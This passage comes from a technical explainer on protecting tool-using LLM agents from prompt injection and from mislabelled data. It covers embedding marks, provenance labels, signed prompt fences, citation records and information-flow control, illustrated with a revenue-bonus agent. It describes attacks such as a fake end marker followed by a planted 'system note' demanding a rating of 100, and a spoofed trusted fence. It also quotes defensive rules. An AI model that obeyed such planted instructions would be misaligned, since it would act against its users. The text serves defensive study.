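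*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), or ISE, gives the model a second, much smaller table with one list of numbers for each type of input: system instructions, user messages, data and the model's own output. The host tags each token with its type, and the model adds the list for that type to the token's own list. The model learns the values in the second table during instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches it to follow instructions.

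Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead. They divide the list into pairs and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

```
instruction token:   (0.3,  0.8)
same token as data:  (-0.8, 0.3)
```

The rotation doesn't change the length of the list or the size of the numbers, and it adds nothing for the model to store. But the model still has to learn what a rotated embedding means. Zverev and colleagues changed the code of six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained each for three passes through about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They did the same with ISE and with a standard design, which marked data with special tokens and an explanation in the prompt.

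The first test of ASIDE placed an unrelated instruction either in the instruction part of the input or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the instruction part and ignored it in the data. Models with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those with the standard design, depending on the model, and did ordinary tasks about as well.

They also tested attacks hidden in data. The table gives the share that succeeded, averaged over the six models. The ISE averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

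| Test | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks similar to its training examples | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45% | 50.8% | 36% |

ASIDE had the lowest average attack success rate in every test, but more than a third of the attacks in the last row still worked. Results also varied widely between models. In that row, the attack success rate fell from 24.3 to 10.8 per cent for Mistral 7B but rose from 45.3 to 50.2 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

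A further experiment suggests the rotation itself causes the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave the hidden instruction ordinary embeddings in a model trained with ASIDE, the model followed it almost twice as often. They also found that ISE probably does worse because the distinction between instructions and data fades after the first layer. A simple classifier could separate the two perfectly in the first layer of an ISE model, but in later layers it did little better than with the standard design. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) tries to strengthen ISE with a second learned list for each type of input.

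Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, carry the mark into every layer. They assign each token to one of four "rings": the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's messages, and outside content such as tool results. As well as adding a learned list to the embedding, they change attention, the calculation that decides how strongly one token influences another. An ordinary model computes a score from the two tokens' contents, here *q* and *k*, each a list of *d* numbers. Zhang and colleagues add a learned number *b* that depends on their rings:

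```
ordinary score:    q·k / √d
modified score:    q·k / √d + b(ring of q, ring of k)
```

The model applies an exponential function to these scores to get weights, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A *b* of −3 would reduce a token's weight to about 5 per cent of its former value before rescaling. Training makes *b* strongly negative when the model's own output attends to outside content, and leaves it near zero for the user's messages.

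Zhang and colleagues report that almost no attacks succeeded on four datasets, including attack types not in the training data, and that the model followed general instructions about as well as before. Tool-using agents are a harder case because the revenue figure is also outside content, and the agent has to read it accurately. The paper's formal requirement to preserve the model's normal behaviour covers the other three rings but not this one. A developer would need to test whether the weaker attention makes the agent misread more figures.

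All these methods require further training and access to the model's parameters, so a company that uses a model through another company's API can't add them itself. The ASIDE experiments also cover only single exchanges, whereas an agent may make dozens of tool calls and use its own earlier output as input.

An attacker can't imitate a mark in the embeddings by writing words into a web page, as they could with a text label, because the host assigns the mark and it stays the same whatever the token is. But the marks are coarse. ASIDE has two classes and the ring system has four, so 41.8, 48.1, 43.8 and 39.6 would all get the same mark for tool data. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could represent more levels. Each new class would still require training, while a host can add `finance-test` to a line of text without changing the model.

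## Does a source label change what an agent does?

A label such as `source: finance-test` prevents a mistake only if the model or other software uses it. Researchers can measure a label's influence on a model by changing the label and nothing else in the context.

### One statement with two labels

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports such an experiment with 450 tasks. The researchers wrote 250 of them, on subjects such as travel, shopping and file management, and adapted 200 from two existing benchmarks. In each task, a model chooses its next tool call under a written policy on which sources may determine the choice. The model may rely on the user's current request, trusted current records and explicit policies, but not on outside notes or outdated records.

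The researchers examined three choices in each task: the tool and two of its arguments. For each choice, they added a statement to the context in two versions that differed only in the label. For an agent that has to enter the North region's revenue in a form, the versions could be:

```
Source status: TRUSTED_CURRENT.     Proposition: Revenue was 39.6 million euros.
Source status: UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL.  Proposition: Revenue was 39.6 million euros.
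```

If the context also contains the right figure, 41.8, from a permitted source, this statement competes with that figure. The researchers made the same comparison with statements that support the right answer, such as one that repeats 41.8.

They tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows how often the model's choice changed when the label went from trusted to untrusted:

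| Change in the model's choice | Competing statement | Supporting statement |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| From wrong to right | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| From right to wrong | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The "untrusted" label on a competing statement therefore corrected more answers than it made wrong. The effect varied widely between models. The two columns in the first row differed by 0.2 percentage points for one model and by 8.7 for another.

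The error rates are more informative than the 5.4 per cent of cases in which the answer changed, because a model that already chooses correctly has no reason to change its answer. The models chose wrongly in 12.2 per cent of cases when the competing statement had the trusted label, and still in 9.5 per cent when it had the untrusted one. Some of these errors would probably have occurred without the statement.

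For four of the models, the researchers also measured how strongly each model favoured the right answer. They used log-odds, which for a token with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and added up the values for all the answer's tokens. A competing statement lowered the total by 2.08 with the trusted label and by 1.10 with the untrusted one. The untrusted label thus removed a little less than half of the statement's effect. For a one-token answer that starts at 90 per cent, the two reductions would give:

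```
no competing statement:       90%
competing, "untrusted":       75%
competing, "trusted":         53%
```

### When the right evidence is missing

A trusted record in the context can hide the influence of an untrusted one, because the model chooses correctly as long as both are there. To test this, the researchers compared each model's choice in three contexts and looked for one particular pattern:

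| Context | What it contains | Choice in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Full | all the evidence | right |
| Mixed | one piece of valid evidence removed | wrong |
| Clean | the same piece removed, and all competing evidence too | right |

Requiring the model to be right in the clean context excludes cases in which the removal left too little information. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an outdated preference specified four. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered two with the full context, four after the researchers removed the authorisation, and two again after they also removed the old preference.

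This pattern occurred in 2.4 per cent of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5 to 4.1 per cent across four models. It shows that some right answers depend on the presence of trusted evidence to outweigh the rest. Fault C creates a similar situation, because the live figure never reaches the model and the only revenue figure in its context comes from the test database. But the audit's tasks have a definite right tool call, whereas the right response to fault C is to stop and get another figure.

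The researchers designed the tasks to contain conflicting evidence, so these rates don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Classifying the evidence also involved judgement. When three outside annotators repeated part of this work, their consensus matched the original labels in 78.9 per cent of cases.

The researchers also warn that their text marker is only a proxy for a real provenance channel, such as the route by which a tool result reaches the model. A model might respond differently to a label that the host always puts in the same place, or to the marks in embeddings described earlier. The audit's marker, `UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL`, is also unusually clear about how to treat the statement, whereas the model has to infer this from the name `finance-test`. The compact line designed for the revenue tool may therefore have less influence than the audit's marker.

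An explicit written policy helps some models. When the competing statement was labelled untrusted, the models chose wrongly in 14.9 per cent of cases without the policy and 9.5 per cent with it. Mistral Small improved by 18.1 percentage points and Llama 3.3 by 6.3, but the two Qwen models improved by only about 2 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no clear benefit. The policy also reduced errors when the statement was labelled trusted, from 15.9 to 12.2 per cent, so it seems to have made the models more careful in general. For the revenue agent, such a policy would take one sentence in the instructions: "Don't use figures from `finance-test`."

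### Prompt fencing

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, combines a label, an explicit rule and a signature. The application wraps each part of the prompt in a "fence", a pair of XML tags with a trust rating and a source. A fence around the revenue result could look like this:

```xml
<sec:fence signature="..." type="data" rating="untrusted"
           source="revenue-tool" timestamp="2026-10-05T09:30:02Z">
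{"revenue_eur_millions": 41.8}
</sec:fence>
```

The signature covers the content and the other attributes. Before the prompt reaches the model, a separate program, not the model, verifies every fence and rejects the whole prompt if any signature is invalid. Peh calls this program a security gateway, but unlike the gateway in fault A, it sits directly in front of the model. The prompt starts with a list of rules for the model, the most important of which is never to treat anything in an untrusted fence as an instruction.

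Peh tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by having them rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Half of the reviews contained a false end marker followed by a "system note" with a request for a rating of 100. Without fences, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded, 141 of 150 against Claude and 119 of 150 against Gemini. With signed fences and the rules, none of 300 attacks succeeded.

The signature check didn't stop any of these attacks. The application had put each malicious review inside a genuine fence with an untrusted rating, so every signature was valid and the security gateway let the prompt through. The whole improvement came from the models' response to the tags and the rules. Peh compared only the raw prompt and signed fences with rules, and didn't test unsigned fences or the rules alone, so ordinary tags with the same rules might have worked just as well.

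A signature helps when an attacker imitates a fence. Peh tested this once with text that closed the untrusted fence and opened a "trusted" one with a made-up signature, and the security gateway rejected the prompt. A host that builds the whole prompt itself could also prevent this attack by escaping the angle brackets in the review. Signatures are more useful when another party supplies the fence, as with the server signature that reveals fault A.

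The tests left out several kinds of attack that Peh lists, including instructions in retrieved documents, misuse of prompt templates, text that claims to come from the system or the assistant, and persuasion. Retrieved documents are an obvious route for an attack on a tool-using agent. All the successful attacks in the baseline relied on false boundaries, so the result is little evidence of how well the fences would work against an attacker who knows about them and adapts. The results also don't show whether the ratings of honest reviews remained accurate.

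Making and checking the fences took 0.224 seconds for 100 samples, or about 2 milliseconds per request. That doesn't count the extra tokens for the tags and rules, or for the 88-character signature in each fence if the security gateway doesn't remove it.

The rules are about hidden instructions, and the wrong revenue figures contain none. A model can follow every rule and still report 43.8, because the rules allow it to use numbers from an untrusted fence as data.

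### Citing an exact excerpt

A fence or a source line describes a tool result as it enters the context. When the model rewrites that result in its own words, the new sentence has no label unless the model or the host adds one. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, train a model to write a provenance record with every sentence of its answer. In simplified form, a record for the revenue figure would be:

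```json
{
  "sentence_id": 1,
  "text": "Revenue in the North region was 41.8 million euros.",
  "provenance": [{
    "tool_id": "RevenueTool_1",
    "source_text": "\"revenue_eur_millions\": 41.8",
    "relation": "Quotation"
  }]
}
```

The record identifies the tool call, an excerpt from its output, and the relation between the excerpt and the sentence. The relation is "quotation" if the sentence repeats the excerpt, "compression" if it shortens the excerpt, and "inference" if it draws a conclusion from the excerpt. In the training data, the excerpt must match the tool's output character for character. About two-thirds of the records are quotations, 23 per cent are inferences, and the rest are compressions.

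A verifier then checks that the record has the right format, that the tool call exists, that the excerpt comes from that call's output, and that the excerpt supports the sentence in the stated way. Ordinary code can do the first three checks, but the last requires a judgement about meaning, and Yu and colleagues use another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score the records.

They started with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that reads text and images. It first learned to imitate answers with correct records. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to this formula:

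```
reward = correct × traceable × (1 + 0.5 × cited calls / all calls)
```

"Correct" and "traceable" are each 1 or 0, so a right answer with one invalid record gets no reward. The last factor raises the reward when the answer cites a larger share of the model's tool calls, which discourages unnecessary calls.

The test had 2,550 questions about images. The model could use seven tools to answer them, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. The provenance F1 score in the table combines the share of the model's records that match the reference records with the share of the reference records that the model found.

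| Training | Correct answers | Traceable answers | Provenance F1 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.9% | no records | no records | 4,949 |
| Tool use with provenance records | 73.6% | 77.5% | 70.7% | 4,034 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 93.6% | 90.5% | 3,486 |

Training with records thus improved the answers as well as the citations. It is less clear how much the strict traceability test contributed. Traceability fell only to 91.7 per cent without the test but to 87.3 per cent without the reward for citing more of the calls, so the reward, which discourages unnecessary calls, apparently improved the citations more than the test did.

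A traceable answer can also be wrong. If both percentages refer to the full test set, 93.6 per cent of the answers were traceable and only 78.2 per cent were correct, so at least 15.4 per cent were traceable and wrong. In those cases, the agent may have accurately cited a tool's mistake, or it may have drawn a wrong conclusion that the judge accepted.

Both could happen to the revenue agent. Under fault A, a sentence that reports 48.1 has an excerpt that matches exactly, just as it has a valid receipt in NabaOS. Without a fault, the model could write "The region qualifies for the bonus" and cite 41.8 as an inference. The threshold is 43 million, so this is wrong, but a string comparison would accept the record because the excerpt matches. A judge model could find the mistake only if it also had the threshold. Wang and colleagues use the term "attributable hallucination" for text that is derived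 from a source but not supported by it.

Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that a valid record doesn't prove that the model used the excerpt to produce its sentence. When they built the training data, they removed each cited piece of evidence, ran the check again, and discarded the record if nothing changed. Together with their other filters, this eliminated about 40 per cent of the 23,655 candidate examples. An agent's host could do the same before an important payment, but it would need another model call for each citation.

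### What summaries do to labels

A host that summarises a long conversation can lose the line that names the test database, as described earlier. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects evidence that such loss is common. In one set of tests, summaries kept an average of only 17 per cent of the constraints users had set, and agents usually did worse with the summaries than with the full conversation. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them. Like a user's constraint, a source label is a short qualification that a summariser may drop as unimportant.

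An agent's conversation can be shortened by replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of rewriting them as a summary. In tests on programming tasks, agents using placeholders solved as many problems as agents using summaries, and cost less to run. For the revenue agent, the placeholder could keep the source line and handle but leave out the figure, so the model would have to open the record to use the figure again.

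Some agents also extract facts from their conversations and store them as memories for later tasks. A contractor's remark that the bonus threshold "might be 40 million" could become the memory "The bonus threshold is 40 million." The review calls this "authority collapse" and cites a study in which it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. That count doesn't measure how often each combination failed. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

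*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, counts a memory as keeping the right authority if it retains the source, attribution or uncertainty that stops a reader from taking the claim as the user's own fact or decision. A memory has gained authority if it drops that qualification and presents the claim as an unqualified fact or a standing rule. The judge ignores whether the claim is true, so the contractor's remark would fail even if the threshold really were 40 million.

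*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes summaries that mix facts from tools with the summariser's own reasoning, which the agent can't tell apart afterwards. The researchers added one model request after each summary to find entries without a source in the conversation, then removed them. This raised the score by between 2.1 and 8.9 per cent on a measure that counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts.

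However, entries with a source were correct only slightly more often than entries without one (92.2 per cent compared with 90.6 per cent). In the failed runs that the researchers analysed, the agents had acted on 29 entries, and a tool's output supported four of them. A filter based on sources would not have removed those four. It would also keep "revenue was 39.6 million", because the test database did return that figure.

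### Letting code act on the label

All these methods rely on a model to follow, cite or preserve a label. Information-flow control instead keeps the labels outside the text and uses ordinary code to allow or block tool calls. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, apply this approach to agents.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains the original design by Debenedetti and colleagues. CaMeL uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The other reads tool results and extracts values from them, but can't call tools or give instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it passes the arguments and their labels to a policy function, which allows or denies the call.

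A simplified version for the bonus could be:

```python
# written by the planning model
revenue = revenue_by_region("North", "2026-Q3")
if revenue > 43.0:
    pay_bonus("North", revenue)

# written by the company
approved = {"finance-live", "rate-service"}

def bonus_policy(revenue):
    return "allow" if revenue.sources <= approved else "deny"
```

The last line allows the payment only if every source of the figure is on the approved list. Under fault A, the host would find the invalid signature and mark the source as "unconfirmed", so the policy would deny the payment. Under fault B, both sources are on the list, so the company would pay the bonus on 43.8.

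Fault C shows a less obvious gap, because a policy on tool calls only checks calls the agent makes. The figure of 39.6 is below the threshold, so the program never requests the payment and the policy never runs. If the test database had held a low figure while the region had really earned 45 million, the staff would have lost their bonus without any warning. The company could prevent this by having the program submit every decision, including a decision not to pay, through a tool with its own policy.

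The policy also has to receive the right value. If the program called `pay_bonus("North")` without passing the revenue figure, the only argument would come from the user's request, and a policy that checks only arguments would allow the call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It keeps the usual loop in which a model reads each result before choosing the next call. Every message has one label for who may read it and another for whether it is trusted. They call the second an integrity label, although it describes the data's source rather than whether the data has changed. The context takes the strictest label of anything in it, and any call the model chooses in that context inherits that label. One example policy permits a call with serious consequences only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Another lets the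 agent send data only to people who may read it.

A single web page would make the whole context untrusted under this rule, so FIDES stores any result that would have this effect in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the content to another tool without reading it. For example, a policy can require a message's recipient to be trusted but still allow untrusted text in its body.

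Sometimes the agent has to know what a variable contains. FIDES can ask an isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The answer's label records the format as well as the source. A company can choose to accept yes-or-no answers from untrusted data, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single bit. That works against prompt injection, but the bonus itself depends on a yes-or-no answer. Under fault A, the isolated model would correctly report that 48.1 is above 43, and that answer would release the payment.

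Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and hides malicious instructions in their tool results. FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced suitable policies, but when the researchers turned off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. The protection therefore came from the code that enforced the labels.

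With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic design when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1, a reasoning model. With the checks off, it completed 6.3 per cent fewer, which measures how much the hidden variables hinder the model.

The formal guarantee covers data that flows directly into a tool call, but an observer can still learn something from which tools the agent calls. For example, if the agent calls the bonus tool only when revenue has passed 43 million, anyone who sees that call can work out that revenue passed that amount, even if no figure leaves the company.

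### The cost of enforcement

A later test in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) suggests that CaMeL's protection can reduce utility, meaning how much legitimate work still gets done. The test compares CaMeL with Progent, which checks tool calls against written policies, and with the paper's own system.

| System | Attacks blocked | Utility | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 s |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 s |

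The researchers stood to benefit from a weak result for a competing system, and CaMeL's utility depends heavily on its setup. In Peh's comparison, CaMeL has a "prevention rate" of 77 per cent and uses 2.8 times the usual number of tokens. The 77 per cent fits poorly with the 99.3 per cent above and is more likely to be the share of tasks that CaMeL completed.

One reason for the sensitivity to setup is that CaMeL writes its program before it sees any tool output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the program must already contain the code to read each tool's output, so the planning model needs to know the exact format. An ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. The tool descriptions in two benchmarks didn't specify these formats, and the researchers had to add them to get reasonable results. They consider this a modest task that a developer does once for each set of tools. The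 revenue tool would be easy to handle because its declared format is a single number, but emails and web pages have no such fixed structure.

An agent can't fully plan some tasks in advance. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list before it knows which tools it needs. In FIDES, reading an untrusted list makes the context untrusted, and the policy may then block the actions needed to complete the tasks.

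The same happens in a long task with mixed sources:

```
user's request                         context trusted
revenue result from the live ledgers   context trusted
agent reads a web page                 context untrusted
agent requests the bonus payment       blocked
```

This is the same spread of cautious labels described for lineage, but here it stops the agent from acting, even if the web page was only about hotel prices. The company could ask a person to approve each blocked call, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading.

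More precise tracking reduces the number of blocked calls. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that the hotel page no longer affects the label. *PACE* (2026) lists newer systems that work with single arguments or actions. Of these, PACT records provenance in fine detail, and AuthGraph keeps a value's observed source separate from what the user's request authorises.

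Finer tracking doesn't help if the doubt is about the value rather than the source. The correct 41.8 and the wrong 43.8 come from the same sources and get the same label, so the policy blocks both or lets both through. If the host set the label by comparing the rate with a second source, as suggested earlier, the policy could block only 43.8.
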